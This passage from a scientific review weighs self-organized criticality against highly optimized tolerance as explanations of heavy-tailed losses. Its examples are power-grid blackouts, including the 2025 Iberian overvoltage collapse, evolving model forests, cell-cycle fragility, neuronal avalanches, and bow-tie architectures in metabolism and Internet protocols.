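As a rough calculation, suppose that demand on the 1,000 lines grows by 2% a year and engineers add 10% to the capacity of every line that fails. Keeping the average loading constant then takes about 208 upgrades a year. If 20 cascades start each year, the average cascade must include about ten lines, which requires a branching ratio of about 0.9. Faster growth in demand, smaller upgrades or fewer cascades would bring the ratio closer to the critical value of one.

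This depends on engineers waiting for lines to fail. The same calculation gives a branching ratio of about 0.8 if planners build half of the new capacity in advance, and close to zero if they build nine-tenths. Real companies forecast demand and build ahead of it, so the strength of the SOC explanation depends on how much of their building is a response to failures, information that the blackout records do not contain.

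On a test network of 382 nodes, blackouts in OPA had a tail exponent of 0.6 for power lost, close to the Scandinavian values but well below the 0.8 to 1.2 in North America. A grid that repeatedly overshoots its critical point might have an exponent of 1, as Bouchaud's sandpile does, but many unrelated mechanisms also give 1.

SOC researchers have also looked for long-term correlations as evidence of SOC. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) found moderate correlations in 15 years of blackouts and similar results in a sandpile model. Such correlations are usually measured by the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series without memory and higher if large values tend to follow large values. In the 22-year record, it is 0.60 to 0.62 in the East and 0.46 to 0.53 in the West. Blackouts in the West thus have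 a heavy tail but show little or no sign of memory.

In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen (2005) questioned the comparison of the power grid to a sandpile because the times between blackouts did not follow the exponential distribution they expected under SOC. Carreras and colleagues replied that these times are consistent with random triggers whose rate changes slowly. They added that the timing of triggers is an input to the grid, so it cannot show whether the grid is critical. The reply seems right, but it also means that the times between blackouts provide no support for SOC.

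### The HOT model of blackouts

*An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts* (Stubna and Fowler, 2003) compares HOT with 15 years of outages in the western United States. It measures losses both in megawatts and in customers without service. Resources are harder to identify than losses. Spare line capacity, reserve generators and protective equipment all limit blackouts, but using the model requires knowing how much a given amount of them reduces the loss.

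Geometry sets b at 2 for a forest, but it doesn't determine b for a grid, where the power from a failed line can overload another line far away. Stubna and Fowler call this problem "nontrivial". The usual PLR formula for the tail exponent, 1/b, matches the western data only if b is about 1, and nothing about a power grid fixes that value in advance.

The model agreed closely with the data for megawatts but not for customers. Stubna and Fowler concluded that resources cannot in general be allocated optimally for two measures of loss at once. This is reasonable, since a factory and a village may use the same amount of power but have very different numbers of customers. When they modified the model to allow for misallocated resources, it fitted both data sets reasonably well.

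That extra freedom makes the fit less informative. A test of HOT would need an independent measure of where the resources are, to check whether the misallocation that improves the fit exists. It is also unclear how much of the mismatch lies in the tail. In the longer record that Carreras and colleagues used, the western exponents for megawatts and customers are 0.98 and 0.92, a difference well within the margin of error.

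### The N-1 rule

Better evidence for HOT comes from how engineers plan grids. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep working after the sudden loss of any single component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Two parallel lines that can each carry 100 MW are therefore limited to 100 MW in total. Operators check that a grid meets the rule by removing each component in turn from a computer model and recalculating the flows and voltages. If any of these falls outside its limits, they change the plan.

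The rule leaves out most combinations of failures. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Planners also protect against some likely combinations, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers, but they cannot afford to protect against every combination.

The calculation can also omit how a failure spreads. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, note that the standard real-time check covers flows and transmission voltages after the grid has settled. It leaves out the overvoltage relays inside power plants, which can disconnect a plant before the grid settles.

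Dobson and colleagues favour SOC but explain large blackouts much as Carlson and Doyle would. They say the events in a large blackout are often rare or unanticipated because engineers have already accounted for the likely ones. This supports HOT's claim about fragility, but protection against likely events does not by itself produce a particular distribution of blackout sizes.

### Repair as feedback and as design

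When engineers strengthen the lines that failed, they provide the feedback that SOC requires. They also put protection where trouble has occurred, as a HOT designer would if they knew only about past failures. Evidence that companies reinforce their grids after blackouts therefore supports both accounts equally.

It would be more useful to compare how far failures spread from different triggers when the grid is equally loaded. If SOC is right, loading should matter much more than the kind of trigger. HOT implies that failures on the planners' list should stop quickly, while others of similar initial size spread. The average spread is easier to measure than the tail of the distribution of blackout sizes. Carreras and colleagues say that one year of line outages from a large utility is enough to estimate it, although dividing the outages by trigger and loading would require more data.

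Hines and colleagues found that blackouts are more frequent at peak hours, which hints that loading matters but does not show that each failure spreads further. They also found more blackouts in late summer and midwinter, but storms explain most of that pattern.

A change in demand growth would provide another test. In the rough calculation for OPA, reducing growth from 2% to 0.5% a year lowers the branching ratio from 0.9 to about 0.6, so very large cascades should become much rarer. In the PLR model, slower growth might leave more money for protection, which would make all blackouts smaller but would not change the tail exponent. The test would need decades of data from a period in which companies kept the same planning rules.

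Power companies' construction records could also show, without any blackout statistics, whether upgrades respond to the last blackout or to a forecast. Under the OPA account, most new capacity should go to lines that recently failed. If most of it goes to lines that have never failed but that planners expect to be overloaded, the feedback from blackouts to upgrades is too weak to hold the grid near a critical point.

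### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 cut off more than 30,000 MW. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage rises when there is a surplus of reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded ones produce it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

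Two episodes of oscillation came first, at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators damped them by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines, as the agreed procedure required. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during the oscillations. They then had less than two minutes:

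| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb about 100 units (MVAr) less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking with it 355 MW of generation that was absorbing 165 MVAr |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
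| 12:33:19 | The peninsula starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have all disconnected |

Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400-kilovolt network there was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European limit of 420. Spain allowed up to 435, which left little or no margin before plants were entitled to disconnect. Reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power were available, but staff had to switch them on by hand.

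### Had anyone anticipated it?

The operators' checks did not predict the collapse. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the grid had met the N-1 rule in all their calculations that morning. The emergency plan dealt mainly with a different danger, a generation shortage that lowers the frequency. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, automatic disconnection of customers worked as designed but could not stop the cascade. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that the disconnections made the overvoltage worse because they further reduced the flow on the lines.

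The contributing factors were already known, however. Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, stresses that the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected". The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the Spanish grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. The expert panel found similar root causes in a 2024 incident in southeast Europe.

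The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), the grid operator, blames some generators for not providing the voltage control that the rules required. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish electricity companies paid for, emphasizes repeated overvoltage before the day of the blackout and a record low number of generators able to control voltage. The expert panel's findings support parts of both accounts. Several conventional generators did not meet the requirements, and many plants had unsuitable protection settings.

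The cause of the Iberian blackout was only partly outside what the designers had anticipated. Engineers knew about overvoltage and oscillations, but their procedures did not account for the possibility that correcting one could cause the other. Albustami and Taha later built a method that detects such cascades, and it flagged the initiating event in a simulation of the Iberian mechanism. It was therefore possible to identify the danger by calculation, although they knew from the blackout what to look for.

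ENTSO-E's president called the blackout a "perfect storm", according to Euronews (2026). Carreras and colleagues had complained in 2016 that the press uses this phrase even for events that should be expected occasionally under a heavy-tailed distribution. A long list of contributing causes is normal for a large blackout and does not show that it was a freak event.

The Iberian blackout fits the OPA model poorly. OPA assumes that voltage is the same everywhere and that cascades spread through overloaded lines, but the Iberian cascade spread while lines were lightly loaded. A broader version of SOC could still describe the blackout as the result of a gradual loss of voltage margin, until each disconnection caused more than one other. But the margin shrank because renewable generation grew faster than the rules changed, which is not the feedback in OPA.

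HOT explains more of what happened, because defences against falling frequency and oscillations worsened a danger they were not designed for. But HOT attributes such failures to a design that works well under expected conditions, and some of the Spanish failures were clear breaches of existing requirements. A careless or poorly enforced design would also have been fragile.

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain has since begun to let renewable plants control voltage, and the panel recommends automatic reactors and a lower voltage limit. According to HOT, these changes should give lasting protection against this kind of blackout. A supporter of OPA would expect companies to use the new margin to run the grid closer to its limits, until large blackouts of some kind were as common as before.

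## Evidence from living systems

HOT applies to living things only if natural selection can produce optimized structures as a designer would. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) tested this in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, using a population of simple model forests that mutate and compete.

### Forests that evolve

Each organism is a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and its genome is the list of cells that hold trees. Sparks are about 77,000 times as likely in the upper left corner as in the lower right. A generation has three steps:

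1. Every grid leaves two offspring. On average, one cell in one of the two switches between tree and bare ground.
2. Grids with a yield below 0.4 die.
3. If more than 1,000 grids remain, those with the lowest yields die until 1,000 are left.

The population contains two types, "hares" and "tortoises", which differ only in how the program calculates their yield. A hare's yield is what remains after a single spark, which hits the same cell in every hare. A tortoise's yield is the average over all possible sparks.

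Both types evolved from random planting into dense forests, with straight barriers around the dangerous corner. The barriers lay in different places in different runs, but the patches of forest between them were similar in size and in their chances of burning. Forests that started at the critical density evolved away from it. They would have stayed there only if the genome recorded nothing but the density and every offspring was planted afresh at random, an assumption Zhou and colleagues call "distinctly abiological".

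Hares lose the barriers that protect against rare sparks. Suppose ten bare cells separate a patch of 40 trees, which burns in 10% of generations, from a patch of 150, which burns in 1%. Filling the gap adds ten trees but raises the average loss per generation from 5.5 trees to 22, so a tortoise should keep the barrier. But a hare that fills the gap has ten more trees than the tortoise in the 89% of generations without a fire.

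The program reserves 50 places for the best grids of each type. In quiet periods, hares take nearly all the others. A spark lands in the lower right quarter of the grid only about once in 445 generations, but highly evolved hares have no protection there, so when one does, the hare population falls back to its 50 reserved places. Tortoises then spread for a few generations until the hares outcompete them again. Without reserved places, one type takes over by luck within about ten generations. Tortoises last indefinitely if they take over, whereas hares eventually die out.

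In a version with larger grids, the tortoises' losses had a power-law tail. The hares' losses had a heavier tail, with an excess of very large ones.

The tortoises' fitness is unrealistic, because no animal's breeding success depends on disasters that have not yet happened. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by replacing the tortoises with hares that mutate slowly, which gave similar results. A slow lineage presumably keeps its outer barriers until the next rare spark, when they protect it. The outcome of selection therefore depends on how quickly organisms adapt compared with how often rare disturbances strike. Hares do not maximize even average yield, although Newman and colleagues suggested that evolution might do this without risk aversion.

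### Specialists and generalists

In *Evolutionary dynamics and highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2005) connected two habitats by migration. In one habitat, sparks were equally likely everywhere, and generalists evolved with barriers spread over the whole grid. In the other, sparks were concentrated, and specialists evolved that did better than generalists until a rare spark wiped them out. Generalists then moved in from the first habitat, their descendants became specialists, and the cycle repeated.

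Regular changes in conditions are less dangerous than disasters that strike at random, because selection can favor traits suited to a regular schedule. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* models two environments that alternate on a fixed schedule. Mutations that specialize in the current environment help a lineage in the long run only if they appear before that environment is half over. After that, a lineage does better if it happens to specialize in the next one.

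SOC and HOT offer conflicting explanations of mass extinctions. Bak and Kim Sneppen argued in 1993 that species evolving in response to one another drive an ecosystem to a critical point, where a mass extinction can occur without an outside cause. Zhou and colleagues report that palaeontologists have largely rejected this view, partly because they attribute the largest extinctions to outside causes such as meteorites. In the HOT account, meteorites are so destructive partly because their rarity gave life on the surface time to specialize. An impact may hardly affect microbes deep underground.

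A 1997 review by McKinney, which Zhou and colleagues cite, links specialization to a higher risk of extinction. This fits the model's hares, although specialists often live in small areas, which would endanger them under any theory. The model has only two types of organism, so it cannot predict how many species an event will kill.

The same kind of specialization may happen within one lifetime. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models the ageing immune system as a limited stock of cells. Memory cells, tuned to past infections, gradually replace naive cells, which could have responded to new ones. As a result, the body becomes better protected against familiar diseases but more vulnerable to unfamiliar ones, even if no cell wears out. Deterioration may also contribute, according to the paper. The immune system is a more promising case for HOT than wild forests, because researchers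 can identify the limited resource and measure how the body divides it.

### A test on the cell cycle

In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) looked for HOT in the controls of cell division. They reasoned that if evolution has made these controls robust yet fragile, the fragile steps should often malfunction in cancer and make good drug targets.

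They used three published models. Two cover a single checkpoint, where the cell either continues or stops. One of these models the G1/S checkpoint, before the cell copies its DNA, and the other models G2/M, before it divides. The third covers the whole cell cycle. The researchers generated hundreds of versions of each model by randomly changing every parameter, typically by up to a factor of ten in either direction. In each version, they calculated how strongly protein concentrations responded to each parameter, then counted how many parameters it took to account for 95% of the total sensitivity.

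| Model | Parameters that account for 95% of sensitivity | Among the most sensitive steps |
|---|---|---|
| G1/S checkpoint | 29 of 44 | Switching off the enzyme CDC25, making cyclin E |
| G2/M checkpoint | 13 of 40 | Activation of the cyclin B–CDK1 complex by CDC25 |
| Whole cycle | 57 of 74 | Protein production in general, making cyclin B |

The rankings hardly depended on the numerical method or the size of the random changes. Ten of the 11 steps that the models had in common received the same classification.

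Several of the sensitive steps were already drug targets. CDC25 inhibitors had slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. A drug against the cyclin E–CDK2 complex had reached a phase I trial, and flavopiridol, which blocks several CDKs, was in 52 active phase I or II trials. Bryostatin-1, which acts against cyclin B–CDK1, was in trials for blood cancers. Nayak and colleagues concluded that fragility and efficacy were strongly correlated.

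This is weak evidence. The paper lists matches without calculating a correlation, and it describes the comparison as "anecdotal". A G1/S parameter picked at random had a two-in-three chance of being on the fragile list, so many of the matches could be due to chance. The G2/M list is short enough for a meaningful test, but that would require counting the drugs that target steps not on the list. Drug developers and modellers also tend to choose the same well-known proteins. An early trial shows only that someone expected the drug to work.

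Experiments on mice partly contradict the predictions. Mice without CDK2 are born healthy, and mice that lack either of the two cyclin E genes have no obvious abnormalities. Mice that lack both genes die before birth unless the placenta has cyclin E. Nayak and colleagues suggest that other proteins can compensate for some failures in fragile steps.

Whitacre (2010) argues in *Degeneracy* that a major source of robustness in living things is degeneracy, in which parts with different functions can partly stand in for one another. For example, cells can break down glucose through either of two pathways. Suppose protein A can do jobs 1 and 2, and protein B can do jobs 2 and 3. If there is a shortage at job 3, spare A can take over job 2 and free B for job 3. The PLR model excludes this by assuming that each unit of protection works against only one kind of event. If the same spare capacity covers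 many rare events, an organism can be robust to common disturbances without becoming as fragile to rare ones as the model implies.

The cell-cycle study also does not test HOT's main claim. Some parameters matter more than others in any network, even a random one. HOT distinguishes common disturbances from rare ones, but the researchers changed all the parameters without regard to how often cells experience such changes. A stronger test would compare common disturbances, such as a change in nutrients, with equally large but rare ones, and would use random networks of the same size as a control. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that their models are coarse and structurally incomplete. Unlike the work on glycolytic oscillations, the study does not identify what the cell gains in exchange for its fragile steps.

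### Neuronal avalanches

The biological case for self-organized criticality concerns the brain. Nerve cells can activate one another, so their activity has a branching ratio, the average number of cells that each active cell activates in turn. Signals die out quickly when the ratio is well below one, and activity can grow out of control when it is above one, as in an epileptic seizure. A ratio near one would let a signal travel far without activating the whole brain.

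Dehghani, who doubts that the brain is critical, describes how researchers usually look for evidence that it is. They record many neurons, divide time into short bins, and count the firings in each bin. An avalanche is an unbroken run of active bins between silent ones, and its size is the total number of firings in the run. If successive bins contain 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0 firings, there are two avalanches, of sizes 8 and 1.

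John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported neuronal avalanches in cortical tissue in 2003. *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems* (Hesse and Gross, 2014) describes evidence of criticality in cell cultures, brain slices and anaesthetized animals, but inconsistent results from awake animals and humans. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that activity in freely moving mice was away from the critical point most of the time. The physicists who analysed the data acknowledged the problem, though one suggested that poor sleep during the experiment might have affected the animals.

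In their 2025 review, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew report a meta-analysis of 143 datasets from work published between 2003 and 2024. They attribute the inconsistency and the long controversy to one methodological choice, not to how the brains behaved. They conclude that evolution, development and day-to-day regulation may all tune the healthy brain towards criticality.

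In *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*, Middlebrooks (2025) interviewed Hengen and Shew about the review. They said that brains operate near the critical point, not exactly at it, and that the benefits of criticality fade gradually with distance from that point. They accept that when a rat presses a lever it has already pressed thousands of times, its brain does not look critical, because the task calls for one fixed pattern. The brain returns towards criticality when the rat walks away. In simulated networks, criticality helped most when a task's difficulty matched the network's size, and it did not help with tasks that were trivial or far too hard for the network.

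Hengen's most striking evidence comes from young ferrets that watched the same moving pattern for hours. The closer an animal's brain was to criticality beforehand, the more its visual cortex adapted, with an R² of 0.99. This fit is hard to assess without knowing the number of animals. Hengen also described unpublished experiments in which mice learned complex tasks in about a fifth of the usual time after researchers used sleep to bring the animals' brains closer to criticality.

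The hypothesis allows departures from criticality during practised tasks, sleep loss and disease, so it can accommodate many results unless "near" criticality is defined numerically. In the simplest branching process, the average cascade size falls steeply but continuously away from criticality, and is ten times smaller at a branching ratio of 0.9 than at 0.99. Hengen does say that the hypothesis would be refuted if children with higher IQs turned out to be further from criticality.

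### Avalanches without criticality

Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe have argued for more than a decade that these statistics do not show criticality. *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?* (2010) reports that avalanche sizes in the recordings they examined looked like a power law on logarithmic axes but failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, while a simulated network known to be self-organized critical passed it.

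Their later objection is more serious because it also applies to data that pass. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015) found power laws in simulated networks that were irregularly active but not critical. The power laws remained even when the researchers replaced the neurons with independent random processes, which cannot trigger one another.

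Neurons that do not influence one another can still produce avalanches of very different sizes if they all follow the same slowly changing firing rate. If a time bin contains λ firings on average, it is silent with probability e^(−λ), so the average avalanche lasts e^λ bins. That is 2.7 bins at λ = 1 and 148 at λ = 5. A recording that mixes quiet and busy periods will therefore contain both very short and very long avalanches.

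Stricter tests compare several exponents. If avalanches that last T bins have sizes proportional to T^γ, the chance of lasting at least T bins equals the chance of reaching the corresponding size, so the tail exponent for duration must be γ times the one for size. A critical branching process satisfies this relation, with a duration exponent of 1, a size exponent of 1/2 and γ = 2. But the relation doesn't depend on criticality, so other processes can satisfy it too. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, Destexhe and Touboul (2021) ran all the tests from a recent study on two non-critical systems, and both passed.

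Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, replies that random processes can imitate many signs of criticality but lack the interactions between neurons and the long-lasting correlations found in living networks. He also disputes the skeptics' claim that a standard model of the cortex transmits no more information near its transition. He finds that information transmission peaks there, as long as random input does not drive the network too strongly.

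The objection succeeds against avalanche statistics alone. Shew's own definition of criticality also requires the system to sit at a boundary where a small change in some parameter abruptly changes its behaviour. The clearest way to show this is to change the parameter, for example with drugs that weaken inhibition between neurons. The debate was still open in November 2026, when *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (Erdi and Ribeiro, 2026) introduced new work on both sides. One of these studies analysed a network whose dynamics never changed and found that the choice of time bins and other processing steps could heavily distort the exponents.

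### Performance and protection

SOC and HOT offer competing explanations of the same losses in the extinction debate, but in the brain they mostly concern different things. A large neuronal avalanche is normally a pattern of activity, not damage, so a heavy-tailed distribution of avalanche sizes does not mean that the brain often fails. A brain could work near a critical point and still depend on specialized structures that protect it against common disturbances.

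The hypothesis that the brain operates near a critical point is also not purely SOC. Hesse and Gross raise the possibility that evolution selected criticality because it is useful. Such selection would resemble the forest owner who reaches the critical point by optimizing only density. The mechanism that keeps the brain near that point may still be self-organizing. Erdi and Ribeiro describe a study which found that a fixed balance of excitation and inhibition cannot keep a network stable when its input changes. The network also needs feedback, such as neurons that respond less after repeated firing.

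Working near a critical point probably makes a brain more fragile. Hengen compares the brain to an F-16 fighter, which is agile because it is almost uncontrollable. The X-29 had the same problem, and Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a similar trade-off between responsiveness and robustness for linear networks. A brain closer to criticality should therefore need a smaller disturbance to tip it into a seizure, unless other structures protect it. Researchers could test this by measuring how close each animal is to criticality and what dose of a convulsant drug causes it to have a seizure. If the animals closest to criticality needed the smallest doses, their greater responsiveness would come with greater fragility. If the doses were unrelated to criticality, researchers could then look for the structures that protect these animals and the disturbances against which those structures fail.

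## Bow-tie and hourglass architectures

In the simplest HOT models, protection is local, so a firebreak protects only the trees beside it. Many organisms and machines depend instead on a few parts that nearly all their functions share. A cell turns many kinds of food into many kinds of molecule, but most of the chemistry passes through a small set of common substances. Biologists call this a bow-tie, because inputs fan in on one side and outputs fan out on the other. Network engineers draw the same shape upright and call it an hourglass. According to *Robustness and complexity* (2023), Doyle believes that essentially all robust complex systems, from aeroplanes to communication systems, have this shape.

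### Metabolism and the Internet

Marie Csete and Doyle described metabolism as a bow-tie in 2004. A year later, Tanaka, Csete and Doyle (2005), in *Highly optimised global organisation of metabolic networks*, worked out the details for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. The first half of its metabolism breaks nutrients down into two kinds of intermediate:

- Precursors are the 12 small molecules, such as pyruvate, from which the cell starts building.
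- Carriers transfer something that many reactions need. ATP carries energy in its phosphate groups, for example, and NADH carries hydrogen and electrons.

The second half builds amino acids, nucleotides, fats and vitamins from the precursors, through long chains of simple steps that reuse the same carriers. On average, a carrier takes part in about 14 reactions, a precursor in 5.5, and any other substance in 2.5.

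The Internet's inputs and outputs are applications at the top, such as browsers and e-mail programs, and physical links at the bottom, such as optical fibre, cable and radio. They connect through the Internet Protocol (IP), a set of rules for addressing and forwarding packets of data. An e-mail program therefore needs no information about whether fibre or radio will carry its messages. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, calls such a middle layer the spanning layer and defines it as the only means of access to the system's resources.

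The Internet's waist was wider until the early 1990s, because several other protocols still competed with IPv4, the version of IP that eventually won (Akhshabi and Dovrolis, 2011, *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*).

### Counting interfaces

Connecting each of m inputs directly to each of n outputs takes m × n interfaces, but only m + n are needed if they all connect through one common form. In a network with 20 applications and 10 kinds of link, a common protocol reduces the number of interfaces from 200 to 30. Adding an eleventh kind of link then takes one new interface instead of 20. Very small systems gain nothing, since two inputs and two outputs need four interfaces either way.

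A core with several intermediates saves fewer interfaces than a core with one. If each of the m inputs and n outputs needs an interface to all k intermediates, the total is k(m + n), which is smaller than m × n only if k is below mn/(m + n). For 100 inputs and 100 outputs, k must be below 50. A core of 12 would need at most 2,400 interfaces instead of 10,000, and fewer if most inputs and outputs connect to only some of the intermediates, as nutrients and products do in a cell.

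Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2015) mention electricity as another example in *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology*. A mill once needed its own river and a stove needed its own fire, but coal, oil and sunlight can now all supply one standard current that powers any appliance.

In a cell, the interfaces are enzymes, and each one takes up part of the genome. Tanaka and colleagues argue that separate pathways for every pair of nutrient and product would require a vastly larger genome, far more complex enzymes, or both. They illustrate the benefit of sharing reactions with a toy metabolism in which molecules are words and each reaction adds or removes the last letter. One way to convert between BAAA, BAB, BBA and BB is to strip each word down to B and build the others up again. Separate pathways between each word and B would take 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 reversible reactions, but BA to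 B and BB to B each occur twice, so merging the duplicates leaves six. No smaller network can convert each of these words into all the others.

Tanaka and colleagues consider metabolism a HOT system partly because of this efficiency under uncertain supply and demand. They use the term more loosely than is done in the forest models. The toy network minimizes the number of reactions rather than the expected loss, and it has no spark distribution.

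### Failure, change and hijacking

Metabolism tolerates large swings in nutrients, but relatively small changes in ATP are lethal, because so many reactions need it at once.

The Internet follows the same pattern. In Carlson and Doyle's example, it tolerates lost routers but not software bugs. When a router fails, the others send packets by another route, and only the users directly behind it lose service. But routers everywhere follow the same protocols, and many run the same code. If a router passes on a malformed message and then crashes because of it, the next router may crash too.

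Spare routers do not help much against such a bug. Suppose three routers can replace one another and each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. All three are then down at once one-millionth of the time. If a shared bug also stops all three for one hour in every 10,000, the time with all three down rises about a hundredfold, and adding a fourth router with the same code would hardly reduce it.

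A core is also hard to change, because everything that uses it has to change too. *Coherence, transformation, and breakdown in living systems* describes the core reactions of metabolism as essentially the same in all known life, while the pathways around them vary widely. Engineers designed IPv6 in the 1990s to replace the Internet's IPv4, which was running out of addresses. IPv6 had made little progress when Akhshabi and Dovrolis wrote in 2011. It has since become widely used, but alongside IPv4 rather than in its place.

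Finally, an outsider can hijack a core. A virus carries genes in the same code as the cell's own, so the cell's machinery turns them into viral proteins. Likewise, IP delivers a computer worm's packets as reliably as it delivers e-mail. In both cases the core is working normally. The common format that reduces the number of interfaces a system needs also gives an attacker access to many targets. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, suggests that the weak points of bow-ties could explain why organisms are fragile to particular agents that have evolved to attack them.

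These dangers are easy to miss because a core that has never failed does not appear in any record of losses. Counting connections can also mislead, so finding the critical parts requires knowing what each part does. A rival theory of "scale-free" networks predicts that the most connected parts, the hubs, hold a network together. Tanaka and colleagues found that removing highly connected carriers such as ATP from a diagram of metabolism leaves the long pathways connected, even though no cell could live without ATP. Removing precursors, which have fewer connections, breaks the pathways up.

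The scale-free theory relies on a power law, such as the one in *H. pylori* metabolism, where the number of substances that take part in at least k reactions falls roughly as k to the power −1.32. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to pooling a few carriers used throughout metabolism with many substances that each occur in only one part of it. As with the fire records, the power law holds for the pooled data but not within a single part, such as amino acid synthesis, where the numbers vary much less.

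### Competition between protocols

Three sets of simulations suggest that cores can arise for reasons other than making a system efficient and robust. If so, finding a core is not enough to show that the system was optimized.

Akhshabi and Dovrolis built a model called EvoArch, in which protocols occupy ten layers and compete within each layer. Its rules are:

1. New protocols appear in random layers. Each one picks the protocols it will use from the layer below at random. Protocols in low layers are general, so almost everything above uses them, while those in high layers are specialized and have few users.
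2. A protocol's value is the total value of the protocols that use it. Those in the top layer have a value of 1.
3. A protocol faces competition from any other in its layer that serves at least 60% of the same users.
4. The lower its value compared with its strongest competitor, the likelier it is to die. At half the competitor's value, the chance is 37% per round. At nine-tenths, it is about 1 in 8,000.
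5. A protocol also dies if everything it depends on has died.

An hourglass usually formed within ten rounds, with its waist near the middle. Protocols in the top layers rarely share enough users to compete. Those in the bottom layers share nearly all their users, so they have similar values and survive. In the middle, each protocol attracts about half of the possible users, and chance makes some much more popular than others, which lets them drive out the rest.

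The protocols that survive at the waist are very stable. In runs of 100 rounds, the longest-lived protocol there almost always lasted more than 50 rounds, while 90% of the others disappeared in fewer than 20. When protocols also differed in quality, the winner came from the worse half in about 30% of runs. If the model is right, the core of a network is often not the best design available. In a version where strong competition discourages new protocols, replacing the winner became practically impossible.

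The model was controversial. *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011), a blog post by one of the conference chairs who had accepted the paper, reports that detractors called it bad science to build a model to produce an answer already known. One reviewer offered the simpler explanation that a global network needs a single system of addresses and IP does little beyond providing one. Akhshabi and Dovrolis replied that this explains a narrow middle but not why the layers widen above and below it. They also varied all the main settings at random and still got a good hourglass in most runs. However, every version assumed that protocols become less general from bottom to top, and much of the result depends on this.

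### Evolved bow-ties

Friedlander and colleagues doubted that this assumption applies to biology and looked for another mechanism. Their networks have several layers of nodes, with links of varying strength between adjacent layers. Selection favours networks whose overall response to inputs is close to a goal, which specifies how strongly each input should affect each output.

A bow-tie network can produce the required outputs if they are partly redundant. Suppose a network has three inputs and three outputs, and each output should be a fixed multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs. Connecting every input directly to every output would take nine links, but a single middle node that computes the sum needs only six, three in and three out. The matrix that maps the inputs to the required outputs has rank 1, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The waist needs at least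 as many nodes as the rank, because signals that pass through r nodes can vary in at most r independent ways.

A bow-tie is one of many solutions, and whether one evolves depends on how mutations work. Friedlander and colleagues compared two kinds of mutation in networks with five layers of six nodes. When mutations multiplied the strength of a link by a random number close to 1, the waist shrank to the rank of the goal in about 80% of runs. When mutations added a random number instead, the waist stayed wider than the rank in at least 94% of runs. Multiplication tends to leave weak links weak, so unnecessary ones fade, whereas addition keeps restoring them. The researchers think multiplication describes the effect of DNA mutations on biochemistry more realistically. No bow-tie evolved under either rule when all the outputs were independent.

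Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*, repeated the simulations with different starting conditions and reached a different conclusion. When all links started out very weak, a bow-tie appeared early on whatever the goal, and the rank determined only whether it lasted. When links started out strong, most networks never became bow-ties, even for a goal of rank 1. Under multiplication, strong links grow faster than weak ones, so a middle node that starts slightly ahead can take over most of the traffic before the others have grown. Itoh and colleagues suggest that bow-ties are a side effect of evolution rather than an adaptation, though they do not rule out that selection also favours bow-ties.

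After networks had adapted to a goal of rank 1, the researchers also gave them a series of new goals with fully independent outputs. The bow-tie's narrow waist persisted for 10,000 generations, although a network with such a waist cannot fully meet those goals.

Optimization can also produce a core. *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018) identifies conditions under which an hourglass emerges in optimized dependency networks. But a bow-tie, like a power law, is not by itself evidence of HOT, because competition and the arithmetic of mutation can produce one too. None of the three sets of simulations includes rare failures of the core, so selection could not act against the fragility that a core creates.

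### Gene regulation in six species

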